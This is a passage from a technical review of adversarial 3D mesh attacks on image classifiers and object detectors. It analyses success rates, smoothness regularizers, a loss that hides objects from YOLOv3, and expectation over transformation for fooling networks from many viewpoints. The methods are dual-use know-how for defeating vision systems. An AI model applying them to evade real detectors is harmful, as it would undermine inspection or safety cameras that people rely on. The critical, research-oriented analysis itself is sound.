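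The experiment used random camera positions from all round the object, at any height from level with it to directly above, and a random light direction. Images that either network misclassified were discarded, leaving 72 combinations of camera and light for each of the seven classes, or 504 images. Each attack tried to make a network classify an image as one of the six other classes, giving 3,024 targeted attacks on each network. The experiment was repeated with the shape fixed and the triangle colours free to change.

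The table gives the share of successful attacks. "All targets" is the average over the six wrong classes, and "hardest target" counts only the class that was hardest to reach. For the easiest target, the rate was 100% in every case.

| What the attack changes | Network | All targets | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | DenseNet | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shape | Inception-v3 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
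| Colour | DenseNet | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Colour | Inception-v3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The two percentages for shape attacks on Inception-v3 are both consistent with seven failures in 3,024 attacks. Some attacks succeeded between classes that have little in common, such as sofa and bicycle. An attack that needed a similar-looking target would have failed on many of the pairs.

The success rates are so close to 100% that they do not show whether it is easier to fool a network by changing shape or colour, or which network is more robust. The sizes of the changes do not settle the comparison between shape and colour either, because Xiao and colleagues measure the two differently.

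These rates are higher than the 88% to 89% that Zeng and colleagues reached by changing surface normals, although their attack was less constrained and any wrong label counted as a success.

The results likely differ because Zeng and colleagues capped the change in every pixel, while Xiao and colleagues let the search trade smoothness for success. Liu and colleagues likewise report that they can always fool the network when they set no limit on the displacements. They argue that realism does not require a limit, since real changes in shape and light are often large and easy to see, but that a limit is useful for measuring how robust a network is.

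### The effect of discarding images and fixing the camera

Xiao and colleagues discarded the misclassified images, so their success rates apply only to views that both networks classified correctly, not to views from a randomly placed camera.

This selection could bias the results in either direction. It removes the views that the networks misclassified before any attack. In that respect, the success rate understates how often the networks would be wrong about adversarial meshes seen from random directions. But it keeps every correctly classified view, whether the network gave "airliner" a probability of 0.99 or only 0.3, just ahead of "warplane". Narrow margins like the second may have been common, because plain grey models under a single light look quite unlike the photographs in ImageNet, and they take less displacement to overturn. Xiao and colleagues publish neither the confidence scores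 for the original images nor the number of images they discarded.

Liu and colleagues collected 75 detailed, coloured models from commercial websites. They rendered them with varied backgrounds, fields of view and viewing directions, and kept the images that ResNet-101, their main classifier, recognized. They plotted its confidence in the correct label for 10,000 of these images and judged the renderings realistic enough for a network trained on photographs. The models kept their surface colours when the attack changed their shape, so a network could still use cues such as the pattern on a turtle's shell. The plain models in Xiao's experiment had no such patterns.

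The fixed camera has a greater effect on the success rates than the discarded images. Xiao's main experiment tests each attack on the same image that the optimizer has been working on. The program can check after every iteration whether the network gives the target label, and continue until it does. A success rate of 99.8% therefore means that the optimizer nearly always finds a solution for the image it works on.

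A fixed viewpoint also makes a solution easier to find. A mesh of 10,000 vertices has 30,000 adjustable coordinates, and they only have to make one image receive a particular label. The optimizer may use details that exist only in that image, such as the exact row of pixels along the wing's edge or a panel that lies almost edge-on to the light. The objective doesn't favor shapes that would also work from one degree to the left.

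Each of the 3,024 attacks on a network also produces its own mesh, so an aeroplane that is classified as a bicycle from the front left is a different object from one that is classified as a bicycle from behind. When Xiao and colleagues tested shapes from camera positions that the optimizer had not used, the success rate fell. Success from a fixed view is a necessary first step towards building an adversarial object, since an attack that failed from that view would also fail from others. The fixed-view result applies directly only where the attacker knows the camera's position and the light in advance, as with a fixed inspection camera above a conveyor belt.

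### Adversarial and random displacements

A network might also fail on an adversarial mesh simply because the surface is rough, in which case moving every vertex at random would work as well as following the gradient. This explanation is implausible for targeted attacks. A random error could fall on any of 999 wrong labels, so it would rarely match the attacker's choice, yet Xiao and colleagues reached their chosen label almost every time. For untargeted attacks, any mistake counts, so an experiment is needed to test whether roughness alone is enough.

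Liu and colleagues compared adversarial and random vertex displacements, limiting both to 0.002 along any axis, or 4 cm on the 40-metre aeroplane. Across 10,000 shapes, the adversarial displacements fooled ResNet-101 more often than the random ones did. Their test with lighting gave the same ordering.

The effect of a perturbation depends strongly on its direction. For small displacements, the loss changes by about Σ dᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the shift in coordinate i and dᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that coordinate. If each shift may be at most ε, the attacker lowers the loss most by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its derivative, which gives a drop of about ε Σ|dᵢ|. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only about ε√(Σdᵢ²). When all n derivatives are equal in size, the first value is √n times the second, or about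 170 times for 30,000 coordinates.

The real factor is smaller, because the derivatives are unequal and those on the hidden side of the object are zero. Even if only 3,000 coordinates mattered, the factor would still be about 55. This fits the ordering Liu and colleagues found. When a random shift does change the label, the original view was probably already close to the network's decision boundary.

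The comparison slightly favours the adversarial side. An optimizer with a limit tends to push many coordinates all the way to it, while random shifts drawn evenly between −0.002 and 0.002 have an average magnitude of only half the limit. A stricter test would match the typical displacement, or the change in the image, instead of the maximum. The calculated factor is large enough that this correction should not reverse the result.

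The test also depends on what counts as a mistake, because ImageNet contains several near-synonymous labels, and an untargeted attack could succeed by changing the prediction from one to another. Liu and colleagues chose the views and backgrounds for their published examples to avoid such pairs.

### Hiding objects from a detector

Attacking a detector requires a different loss, because a detector produces many overlapping boxes instead of a single list of probabilities. Xiao and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a fast detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. YOLOv3 divides the image into a grid of Z × Z cells and predicts B boxes for each cell. Each box has four coordinates, a score for whether it contains an object, and a probability for each class.

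For a disappearance attack, they use a loss from earlier work by Eykholt and colleagues on physical attacks against detectors:

L_adv = max H(z, b, y′, g(I′)), taken over all cells z and boxes b

H is the probability that box b in cell z contains an object of class y′. Here y′ is the label the attacker wants to remove, whereas in the classifier attack it is the label the attacker wants the model to predict. The printed formula is correct for minimization.

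The loss uses the maximum probability because detectors usually propose several boxes for one object and then discard the weaker duplicates. Suppose three boxes around a table have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the user's threshold is 0.5. If the attacker lowered only the first box's probability to 0.3, the second box would take its place, and the detector would still report the table. The loss is 0.8 at first, so the gradient comes only from the first box. Once that box's probability falls below 0.7, the second box has the maximum and supplies the gradient. When the loss drops below 0.5, the detector no longer reports a table anywhere in the image.

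Taking the maximum over boxes is efficient but somewhat jerky, because each step works on a single box and may raise the score of another. A grid of 13 × 13 cells with three boxes per cell gives 507 candidates. The formula as written also applies to the whole class, so it would hide both dogs in a picture with two. To hide only one, the attacker would have to restrict the maximum to boxes near it. Removing every detection would require taking the maximum over all classes as well.

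Xiao and colleagues built a computer-generated room with a desk and a chair, lit by one distant light and only a little ambient light, which suits an attack through shading. On the desk they placed the Stanford Bunny, a scanned rabbit model that graphics researchers often use for tests. They changed either the rabbit's shape or its colours to make YOLOv3 either miss the table or report nothing at all. They show one successful example for each of the four combinations and describe the changes as almost unnoticeable.

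The attack leaves the table untouched. Only the rabbit differs from the original scene, and even a perfect detector would not label it "rabbit", because COCO has no class for rabbits. The rabbit can affect the table's detection because YOLOv3's layers combine information from wider and wider areas of the image, so the pixels that show the rabbit also influence the scores of boxes around the table and the chair. An attacker could therefore hide an object from the detector without touching it, by placing another object in the same picture.

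The second demonstration used a real outdoor photograph of a dog and a bicycle, into which the researchers rendered a mesh. To match the mesh's lighting to the photograph, they estimated the sky's light with an existing tool and converted the result for the differentiable renderer. They then altered the mesh's shape until YOLOv3 no longer detected the dog and, in a separate attack, until it no longer detected the bicycle. When they inserted the unaltered mesh as a control, YOLOv3 still detected the target in each case, so the mere presence of an extra object does not explain the failures.

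Only the background in these pictures is real. The same simple renderer that supplied the gradient also drew the mesh. The camera, the mesh's position and the estimated light stayed fixed during optimization, as in the classifier experiment. An attacker who placed a solid copy of the mesh beside a real bicycle would have to deal with shadows, an approaching camera and a moving dog.

Xiao and colleagues write in their introduction that shape and colour changes can consistently fool both classifiers and YOLOv3 under any fixed viewing conditions. They support this with thousands of attacks on classifiers, but their evidence for the detector is these two demonstrations, which consist of four pictures of one room and two attacks in one photograph. They don't report how many scenes, positions or target objects the method failed on. The demonstrations show that an altered mesh can hide a neighbouring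 object, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

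## Regularizers that keep the altered mesh smooth and intact

Xiao and colleagues minimize an objective in which only the perceptual loss keeps the aeroplane's surface from crumpling. This loss is a regularizer, a penalty that discourages solutions the attacker does not want. Attackers use several kinds of regularizer, and each prevents only some forms of damage.

### Damage to an unconstrained mesh

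A spike forms when one vertex moves much further than its neighbours. A triangle flips when one corner crosses the opposite edge, which takes a move of only 0.01 in a triangle 0.01 high. The flip reverses the order of the corners, so the cross product gives a normal that points into the aeroplane. The shading formula then usually gives the triangle only ambient light, and it appears as a dark speck. A self-intersection occurs when two parts of the surface pass through each other, as when the lower skin of a thin wing rises through the upper skin. The picture may still look normal, because the renderer draws only the nearest surface, but the mesh no longer separates inside from outside, and a 3D printer needs that separation. Even without these defects, neighbouring triangles can tilt in opposite directions and make a smooth panel look grainy.

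Nicolet, Jacobson and Jakob (2021), in *Large Steps in Inverse Rendering of Geometry*, explain why gradients from a renderer damage a mesh. Shading gives every visible vertex a small derivative, while the silhouette gives very large derivatives to the few vertices on the outline and none to the rest. In their simplest example, a row of evenly spaced vertices between −1 and 1 has to shrink to half its length. The first step pulls the two end vertices so far inward that they overtake their neighbours. The next step does the same to the next pair, and the row ends up tangled. Later steps rarely repair the damage, because the distortion hardly shows in the image and a hidden, inverted triangle has no gradient.

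The Mitsuba renderer's tutorial *Shape optimization* shows a 3D example in which a few plain gradient steps turn the mesh into an "unusable mess of triangles". This task is more demanding than an attack, because the optimizer has to turn one shape into a very different one. Nicolet and colleagues acknowledge that plain gradient descent can be enough for small changes that alter the image only through shading.

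Attacks without penalties can still produce flawed meshes. In *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) moved mesh vertices to fool classifiers that take a point cloud, a list of points on the surface, instead of an image. They report self-intersections and "flying vertices" far from the rest of the object. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* (2021) describes spiky results from a version of its attack without a smoothness penalty.

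### The Laplacian loss on displacements

For attacks on shape, the perceptual loss in *MeshAdv* is

L_perceptual = Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

The inner sum runs over the vertices q that share an edge with vertex i, so the formula counts every edge twice. Xiao and colleagues say they added this regularizer because moving vertices may cause unwanted changes in the mesh's topology. The list of faces never changes, so they presumably mean folds and self-intersections.

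Suppose five vertices lie in a row on a flat panel, and the attacker moves them perpendicular to it. The penalty sums the squared difference in displacement across each edge, counting every edge twice. If only the middle vertex rises, by d, the displacements are (0, 0, d, 0, 0). Two of the four edges have a difference of d, so the penalty is 4d². A wider bump, (0, d/2, d, d/2, 0), reaches the same height, but each of its four edges has a difference of d/2, so the penalty is only 2d². If all five vertices rise by d, the penalty is zero, however large d is.

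The loss therefore limits how rough the change to the mesh is, but not how large. Moving the whole aeroplane ten metres to the left would add nothing to the loss, and bending a wing gradually would add little.

The loss penalizes broad bumps even less on a surface than on a row. In a regular mesh of equilateral triangles, each vertex has six neighbours, so a spike of height d adds 12d² to the loss. A cone of the same height adds about 11d² whether it is ten triangles wide or a hundred, because its slope falls as its area grows. The attacker can therefore raise hundreds of vertices without adding more to the loss than one spike would. More generally, when vertices move perpendicular to a flat regular mesh, the loss is about 3.5 times the tilted area times the square of the tilt in radians, regardless of the size of the triangles.

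**The "average distance" in *MeshAdv*.** *MeshAdv* reports an average distance beside each success rate. It calculates this value with the Laplacian loss, so the value is a sum of squared differences between neighbouring displacements and does not measure how far any vertex moved. For shape attacks on DenseNet, the value averaged over all targets is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Reading it as a length would wrongly give 3.6 millimetres on the 40-metre aeroplane.

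It is also unclear how to convert the figure into a typical difference between neighbours. If it is the plain sum in the formula, and the mesh has 10,000 vertices and 30,000 edges, neighbouring displacements differ by about 1 millimetre on the aeroplane. If the program divided the sum by the number of terms, they differ by about 27 centimetres. The plain sum is more plausible. It corresponds to a tilt of about 0.4° over an area of 1, which changes the brightness by about 0.005 under a light at 45°. That is close to the typical pixel change Zeng and colleagues measured for successful pixel attacks. Differences of 27 centimetres would tilt small triangles by 20° or more, and the published pictures would look much rougher than they do.

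### Laplacian smoothing of positions

Other attacks apply the smoothness penalty to the altered positions instead of the displacements. Zhang and colleagues use this version:

δᵢ = vᵢ − (average position of the neighbours of vᵢ)

L_smooth = Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²

The vector δᵢ is short where the surface is nearly flat and long at a spike or a sharp edge. The table compares the two penalties for the row of five vertices. The smoothing penalty is summed over only the three inner vertices, because each end vertex has only one neighbour.

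| Displacements | Pattern | Laplacian loss on displacements | Laplacian smoothing of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d, d, d, d, d) | Uniform shift | 0 | 0 |
| (0, d/4, d/2, 3d/4, d) | Ramp | 0.5d² | 0 |
| (0, d/2, d, d/2, 0) | Bump | 2d² | 0.25d² |
| (0, 0, d, 0, 0) | Spike | 4d² | 1.5d² |
| (d, −d, d, −d, d) | Zigzag | 32d² | 12d² |

Smoothing vertex positions permits displacements that grow steadily across a surface as well as uniform shifts, so an attacker could tilt a whole panel and be penalized only at its borders. Hull and colleagues describe Laplacian smoothing as minimizing the deviation between original and altered vertices, but neither formula does that, since both are zero for a uniform shift.

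The two penalties differ most where the original mesh has sharp features. Suppose the panel has a ridge of height h at the middle vertex. The penalty on positions is 1.5h² before the attack begins, and the optimizer can reduce it to zero by flattening the ridge. The penalty on displacements is zero if the ridge is left alone and 4h² if it is flattened. An aeroplane has many such features, including the trailing edges of its wings, so a heavy weight on position smoothing would round them off even if the network's output did not change. The closed surface would also tend to shrink, because the average position of a vertex's neighbours on a convex part is slightly inside the object.

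### Edge lengths and creases

An edge-length loss acts directly on long, thin triangles. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), an attack on infrared cameras that optimizes a mesh and a flat pattern, uses the average length:

L_edge = (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_M) / M

Here l_k is the length of edge k and M is the number of edges. Another form averages (l_k − l₀)², where l₀ is a target length. If the target is zero, both forms are smallest when all vertices lie at a single point. Scaling the aeroplane down by 10% reduces the average length by 10% and the average squared length by 19%, without making the surface any smoother. Another part of the objective must prevent this shrinkage.

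The loss also increases only slightly when an attack makes the small tilts it needs to change the shading. Suppose the five vertices are 0.01 apart and the middle one rises by 0.001, which tilts the surface on each side of it by 5.7°. Its two edges grow by only 0.5%, and the optimizer could cancel the resulting increase in the loss by shrinking the row by 0.25%. A spike 0.05 high, by contrast, makes the same two edges about five times as long. An edge-length loss therefore helps prevent flying vertices but does almost nothing to prevent graininess.

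*Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* compares each edge with its original length instead. The penalty is zero for the unaltered mesh and grows when an edge becomes longer or shorter, so it no longer rewards shrinking. It still permits bending, since folding a sheet along an existing edge changes no edge lengths. It is also the same for a bump and a dent of equal depth in a flat panel.

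A normal-consistency loss penalizes folds by comparing the unit normals n_a and n_b of triangles that share an edge. In its usual form, each edge adds 1 − n_a · n_b to the loss, which is 0 if the surface is flat across the edge, 1 if the triangles meet at a right angle and 2 if one is folded back onto the other.

Zhang and colleagues call one of their penalties an edge-length loss, but its formula contains no lengths:

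L = Σ (cos θ + 1)²

θ is the angle between the two faces at an edge, and the term is zero when θ is 180°, so the formula describes a flat surface as the ideal. It is a crease penalty, and compared with the usual form, it is very tolerant of gentle creases. When two neighbouring triangles tilt by 5.7° in opposite directions, their normals differ by 11.4°. The usual form gives a cost of 0.02, and the squared form gives 0.0004. At a right angle, both give 1. Like smoothing of positions, either form also penalizes creases that belong to the object, such as the line where a wing meets the fuselage.

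### Limits on how far the surface moves

The Chamfer distance measures how far the altered shape lies from a reference shape. For two sets of points A and B, Zhang and colleagues define it as

L_c = (1/|A|) Σ min ‖a − b‖² + (1/|B|) Σ min ‖b − a‖²

The first sum takes each point a in A and finds the nearest point b in B, and the second does the reverse. Some versions use plain distances instead of squared ones. The reference is usually the original mesh, but *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* uses a sphere, so reducing the distance there makes the mesh rounder.

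Unlike the Laplacian penalties, the Chamfer distance discourages moving the whole object. But because it is an average, a few bad vertices barely change it. In a set of 10,000 vertices, one spike of height 0.05 adds about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Raising every vertex by 0.001, which nobody would notice, adds about 2 × 10⁻⁶, eight times as much. The distance also depends only on the set of vertex positions, so it stays zero if two neighbouring vertices swap places, even though the swap tangles the triangles around them. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found self-intersections and sometimes flying vertices when they used the Chamfer distance alone.

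A hard limit restricts how far each vertex can move. In their comparison with random displacements, Liu and colleagues used a limit of 0.002 per axis, so a vertex could move at most 0.0035 diagonally, or 7 centimetres on the aeroplane. Zhang and colleagues limit the length of the displacement instead. If Δvᵢ is longer than the limit ε, they replace it with εΔvᵢ/‖Δvᵢ‖, which shortens it to ε without changing its direction.

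Such a limit can rule out collisions between separate parts of the object, although it does not make the surface smooth, since all five patterns in the table have the same largest displacement. If no vertex moves further than ε, no point on any triangle does either, so two parts that start more than 2ε apart cannot meet. With Liu's limit, the upper and lower skins of a wing thicker than about 0.007 cannot collide. The Laplacian, edge-length and crease penalties cannot rule out such collisions, because they compare only neighbouring vertices or triangles, and the two skins are neighbours only where they join.

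Attackers combine penalties to cover these gaps. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* uses normal consistency, edge length, Chamfer distance and Laplacian smoothing. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses Chamfer, Laplacian and edge-length terms in an attack that also changes colour.

### Smoothness against success

Every smoothness penalty weakens the attack by suppressing fine ripples in the mesh. These ripples change the image most for a given displacement because raising a vertex by the same distance tilts a small triangle more than a large one.

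How strongly a regularizer penalizes narrow ripples depends on its formula. When a ripple on a flat panel is much wider than the mesh triangles, halving its width at the same height doubles the tilt, quadruples the Laplacian loss on displacements, and multiplies the position-smoothing loss by sixteen. If the attacker also halves the height, the tilt and the displacement loss return to their original values, but the position-smoothing loss is still four times its original value. The displacement loss, which *MeshAdv* uses, therefore restrains tilt about equally at every scale. Position smoothing pushes the attack towards broad undulations, while a hard limit on displacement pushes it towards fine ripples.

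Xiao and colleagues do not plot success against λ. They tuned λ for each attack, so harder targets led to rougher meshes rather than lower success rates. The hardest target had 3.6 times the Laplacian loss of the easiest on DenseNet, and 4.8 times on Inception-v3. Because the loss is a sum of squares, making the same pattern of displacements about twice as large would produce these ratios. Averaged over all targets, the loss was a third lower for attacks on Inception-v3 than for attacks on DenseNet (1.2 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.8 × 10⁻⁴), which is weak evidence that Inception-v3 is easier to fool through shape.

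In an attack on image classifiers, Huang and colleagues multiplied all their penalties by a common factor of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. With the smallest factor, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on most of eleven networks. With the largest, the lowest success rate on any network was a little above 30%, but the images were closer to the originals, scoring 0.95 instead of 0.87 on a standard similarity measure that gives identical images a 1. The factor also multiplied a penalty on changes in the rendered image, which depend partly on colour, so the experiment does not isolate how smoothing the shape affects the success rate.

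The most detailed measurements come from point-cloud classifiers. Zhang and colleagues attacked PointNet, an early example, with 250 shapes from ten classes. With all three penalties, the attack succeeded on 85.4% of the shapes. Removing the Chamfer distance raised the rate to 96.6%, as expected with one fewer constraint. Removing the crease penalty raised it to 85.8%, a difference of one shape, while removing Laplacian smoothing lowered it to 74.7%.

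That last result contradicts the idea of a simple trade-off, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain it. Without smoothing, the optimizer may produce distorted triangles and flying vertices that are hard to correct later. If so, a penalty can help the search as well as restrict it. Success also depended on the condition of the original mesh. It was only 57.2% on models whose surfaces had gaps or badly joined triangles, perhaps because vertices on opposite sides of a gap are not neighbours, so smoothing does not hold them together.

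When Zhang and colleagues set the hard limit to 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the attack's success rate was 5.5%, 23.8%, 54.4% and 74.1% respectively. Their standard limit was 0.1, which is 2 metres on a 40-metre aeroplane scaled to span −1 to 1. Liu's attacks on images worked with displacements far below 0.02. The comparison is rough because the models may be scaled differently, but it is consistent with the different inputs the two kinds of network receive. A point cloud records only positions, which a displacement of 0.002 hardly changes, but moving a mesh vertex that far can visibly change the brightness of a small triangle in the rendered image.

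Against PointNet, the attack's success rate fell as the mesh became finer, from 96.3% with 2,000 triangles per object to 85.4% with 8,000 and 46.7% with 32,000. Penalty settings and mesh densities that suit one kind of network may therefore not suit another.

### Building smoothness into the search

A penalty forces a compromise with the attacker's goal, and Nicolet and colleagues point out two other drawbacks. First, a single weight may not suit an object with both smooth and sharp regions. Second, the derivative of a Laplacian penalty at one vertex depends only on its immediate neighbours, so smoothing spreads by one ring of vertices per step. When they reconstructed a bust of Nefertiti from 25 views, adding a penalty made the mesh look much better, but it still contained many self-intersections.

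They smooth each step instead of the result. *Computational Design of Free-Form Lampshades* (2026), which uses their method to shape lampshades, writes the update as

x ← x − η (I + λL)⁻² ∂Φ/∂x

Here x contains the vertex positions, Φ is the objective, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. L is the mesh Laplacian, a matrix that compares each vertex with its neighbours. Multiplying by the inverse, called preconditioning, shrinks the rapidly alternating parts of the gradient much more than the slowly varying parts.

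In a long row of vertices, L subtracts the two neighbours' values from twice the vertex's own value, so it multiplies a zigzag, in which each value is the negative of its neighbours, by 4. With λ = 25, the setting used for the lampshades, preconditioning divides the zigzag part of the gradient by (1 + 4 × 25)², about 10,000. It reduces a wave that spans 100 vertices by only about 17% and leaves a uniform shift unchanged.

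The exponent of −2 comes from a change of variables. Mitsuba describes the method as optimizing a latent variable u instead of the vertex positions x. If u = (I + λL)x, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by (I + λL)⁻¹, and converting the step in u back into a step in x multiplies it by (I + λL)⁻¹ again.

Fine detail can still develop, because the objective does not penalize it and the gradient can point in the same direction for many steps. Solving for the inverse also spreads a local change over the whole mesh in a single step. *Computational Design of Free-Form Lampshades* uses the method because plain Adam steps on the vertices tended to produce folds and self-intersections.

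Reconstruction and design often need broad changes of shape, while an attacker may depend on the fine-scale tilts in the surface that preconditioning slows down. An attacker who used preconditioning would probably get a cleaner mesh, but might need more steps or larger displacements. Neither work tests its method against a network.

A stricter option is to give the attacker fewer variables. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* projects the displacements onto eigenvectors of the Laplacian, which are wave patterns on the surface, ordered from gradual to rapid. With only the first 50 patterns, an attack has 150 unknowns, three per pattern instead of three per vertex, and it cannot form a spike on a single vertex. The project trained a neural network to produce the altered surface directly, which is harder than optimizing one mesh at a time. The results were discouraging,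 and some attacks looked extremely unnatural. However, the paper mentions a suspected bug in the part that used the Laplacian, so these results are only weak evidence against limiting the variables this way.

Animators reduce the number of variables with a cage, a coarse mesh around the object whose corners control the vertices inside. Each vertex's displacement is a weighted average of the corners' displacements, so 50 corners would again leave 150 unknowns. A cage can stretch a wing or bend a fuselage but cannot roughen a panel, so an attacker would have to fool the network by changing the object's proportions and outline instead of its fine shading.

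### What people recognized

The numerical penalties are substitutes for human judgement, and Xiao and colleagues also tested their images on people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, they showed participants adversarial images that DenseNet or Inception-v3 had misclassified. Each image appeared for two seconds, and the participant then had unlimited time to choose between the true class and the attacker's target, shown in random order. Five people judged each image. The 49 participants gave 3,820 answers, of which 99.29% were correct.

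The reported numbers are slightly inconsistent. Xiao and colleagues write that each participant could complete at most 50 trials, which would allow at most 2,450 answers from 49 people. Perhaps the limit applied to each batch of images rather than to the whole study. There were so few errors that the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

That result concerns recognition. A participant who sees an aeroplane with a dented, grainy wing will still choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle", probably even if the damage is obvious. The study therefore supports the claim that people still recognize the altered objects, but not the stronger claim, also made by Xiao and colleagues, that the changes are negligible to human perception. To test the stronger claim, they could have shown the pristine and adversarial versions side by side and asked which one had been altered. People who could not see the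 difference would be right about half the time.

Viewers also had only two seconds with one picture, which showed the object only from the camera position used in the attack. Someone who walks around a solid copy can notice a ripple from the way its shading changes. No formula in this section predicts when people will notice one, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers lack a measure of how similar two 3D shapes look to people.

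## Success from viewpoints not used in the optimization

An adversarial aeroplane is of little use to an attacker if the network labels it "airliner" again once the camera moves a few degrees. To make one shape that fools the network from many viewpoints, the attacker has to include many of them in the optimization.

### One set of vertices, several cameras

At each step, the program renders the same mesh from every camera, computes a loss for each picture and adds the losses together. Each vertex then gets the sum of its derivatives from all the pictures, and the optimizer moves it once. Liu and colleagues print this update for an attack on lighting. For an attack on shape, it becomes

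V ← V − γ Σᵢ (∂C/∂Iᵢ)(∂Iᵢ/∂N)(∂N/∂V)

Here Iᵢ is the image from camera i. The last factor is the same for every camera, because a triangle's normal doesn't depend on the camera's position.

Suppose a triangle on the aeroplane's nose appears in two pictures, and moving one of its corners outward by a small unit would lower the first picture's loss by 3 and raise the second's by 2. The total loss would fall by 1, so the optimizer moves the corner outward and the second picture gets slightly worse. Cross-entropy limits how long this can continue, because a picture's gradient grows as the target class becomes less likely. With the simple loss −log p, where p is the target's probability, the gradient with respect to the target's raw score has magnitude 1 − p. This is 0.1 for a picture in which "bicycle" already has a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one in which it has a probability of only 0.01.

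Such conflicts depend on how much of the surface the cameras share. On a sphere seen from far away, two cameras 15° apart share 92% of their visible surface. At 60° they share two thirds, and on opposite sides they share nothing. When cameras are far apart, the optimizer can therefore treat their views almost separately, by changing different parts of the mesh.

Liu and colleagues altered a mesh of a jaguar so that a classifier labelled it a cat from one view and a dog from another. They did this by setting a different target label in the loss for each view. They also altered a mailbox so that the classifier mislabelled it from several angles. These are single examples, and a jaguar already looks rather like a cat, but they show that an attacker can control several views of a shape at once, as long as those views are in the optimization.

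### Expectation over transformation

A real camera could be anywhere within some region, so the attacker wants success over the whole region. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a probability distribution over conditions and minimizes the expected loss. They treated 3D rendering as part of the transformation. For a mesh, the objective is

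E[L_adv(R(S′; P, L))] + λ L_perceptual(S′)

where E is the average over cameras P and lights L drawn from the chosen distribution D. A program can't compute this average exactly, so it draws a batch of random conditions at each step and averages their losses. Over many steps, the optimizer sees thousands of slightly different pictures, and a detail that works in only one of them gains it little.

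Athalye's group used EOT to choose the colours of their printed turtle. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. The method also applies to vertices. However, it does not ensure success under conditions outside D, so an attacker who samples cameras only from the aeroplane's left side has no reason to expect success from the right.

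Adding up the losses from a few fixed cameras is a rough version of EOT that replaces the full distribution of views with a small set. The optimizer can then overfit to details of those particular images. Testing on new views shows how much it has overfit.

### Twenty new views within the same range

Xiao and colleagues tested shape attacks this way. They optimized a mesh over 5, 10 or 15 azimuth angles, then rendered it from 20 new views within the same range and counted how often the network gave the attacker's chosen label. The table gives the success rates on the new views. The figures in brackets are the width of the range divided by the number of views used in the attack.

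| Views used in the attack | Azimuth 45° to 60° | Azimuth 35° to 70° | Azimuth 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% (3° per view) | 45% (7° per view) | 28% (12° per view) |
| 10 | 73% (1.5° per view) | 58% (3.5° per view) | 38% (6° per view) |
| 15 | 79% (1° per view) | 74% (2.3° per view) | 48% (4° per view) |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a wider range makes success harder and that more views help. The figures in brackets suggest a simpler pattern, in which the gap between neighbouring attack views predicts most of the differences in the table. From the densest spacing to the sparsest, the success rates fall almost steadily: 79%, 73%, 74%, 67%, 58%, 48%, 38%, 45% and 28%.

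The width of the range also seems to matter. The attack over the widest range reached 38% with one view per 6°, while the attack over the middle range reached 45% with slightly sparser views. When the range is wide, one set of vertices must work in more varied images, so some loss is expected even with very dense views.

In the sparsest case, the optimizer used five evenly spaced views across 60°, so a new view was never more than about 7.5° from one of them, and typically about half that. Even so, the network gave the chosen label only 28% of the time. The optimizer may not have fooled the network from all five original views at once. Xiao and colleagues don't give the success rate on those views, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from moving the camera.

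They also leave out the network, the objects and the number of meshes behind each percentage. There must have been several meshes, because 20 views of a single mesh can only give success rates that are multiples of 5%. All the new views lie inside the range used for the attack, which is at most 60° wide, so the test doesn't cover views from the other side of the object.

The share of pictures that the network misclassified is at least as high as the targeted success rate in the table. When that rate is 28%, some of the other 72% of pictures may also have been misclassified, with a third label such as "warplane".

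### Five hundred views of one shape

Liu and colleagues obtained much lower rates. They sampled 500 random views of one shape, all of which the classifier recognized before the attack. They optimized either the shape or the lighting using one or five of the views and tested the result.

| Views used in the attack | Altered shape: success | Altered lighting: success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 29.4% |
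| 5 | 3.6% | 64.2% |

The shape column corresponds to 3 of 500 views after an attack on one view and 18 of 500 after an attack on five. Even these small counts may overstate success on new views. The caption calls the test views unseen, but the paper's text describes a test on all the views. The 29.4% for lighting fits 147 views out of 500, but no whole number out of 499 rounds to it, which suggests that the count includes the views used in the attack. If the altered shape fooled the classifier from all the views used in the attack, it succeeded on only 2 of 499 new views in the first case and 13 of 495 in the second.

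With five views, then, Xiao and colleagues report between 28% and 67%, and Liu and colleagues report 3.6%. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Xiao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of test views | 15°, 35° or 60° of azimuth | Not stated |
| Goal | One chosen wrong label | Not stated, probably any wrong label |
| Limit on displacements | Apparently none, only a roughness penalty | Not stated for this test; 0.002 per axis in another |
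| Views used in the attack | 5, 10 or 15 | 1 or 5 |
| Test views | 20 per mesh | 500 of one shape |

The goal cannot explain the gap, because Liu's was probably the easier one and should have led to higher rates.

The range of views most likely explains the difference in success rates. If Liu's 500 views were spread evenly around the shape, a success rate of 0.6% would match a mesh that works only within about 9° of the attack camera, because a circle of that radius covers 0.6% of a sphere. Five such circles would cover 3%, close to the reported 3.6%. Xiao's results also suggest that success falls off within a few degrees of the attack views. The two experiments may therefore agree about how an adversarial shape behaves, and the percentages may differ mainly because Liu's group tested at much larger angles from the attack views. The calculation assumes evenly spread views and relies on very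 few successes, so it shows only that the results are compatible.

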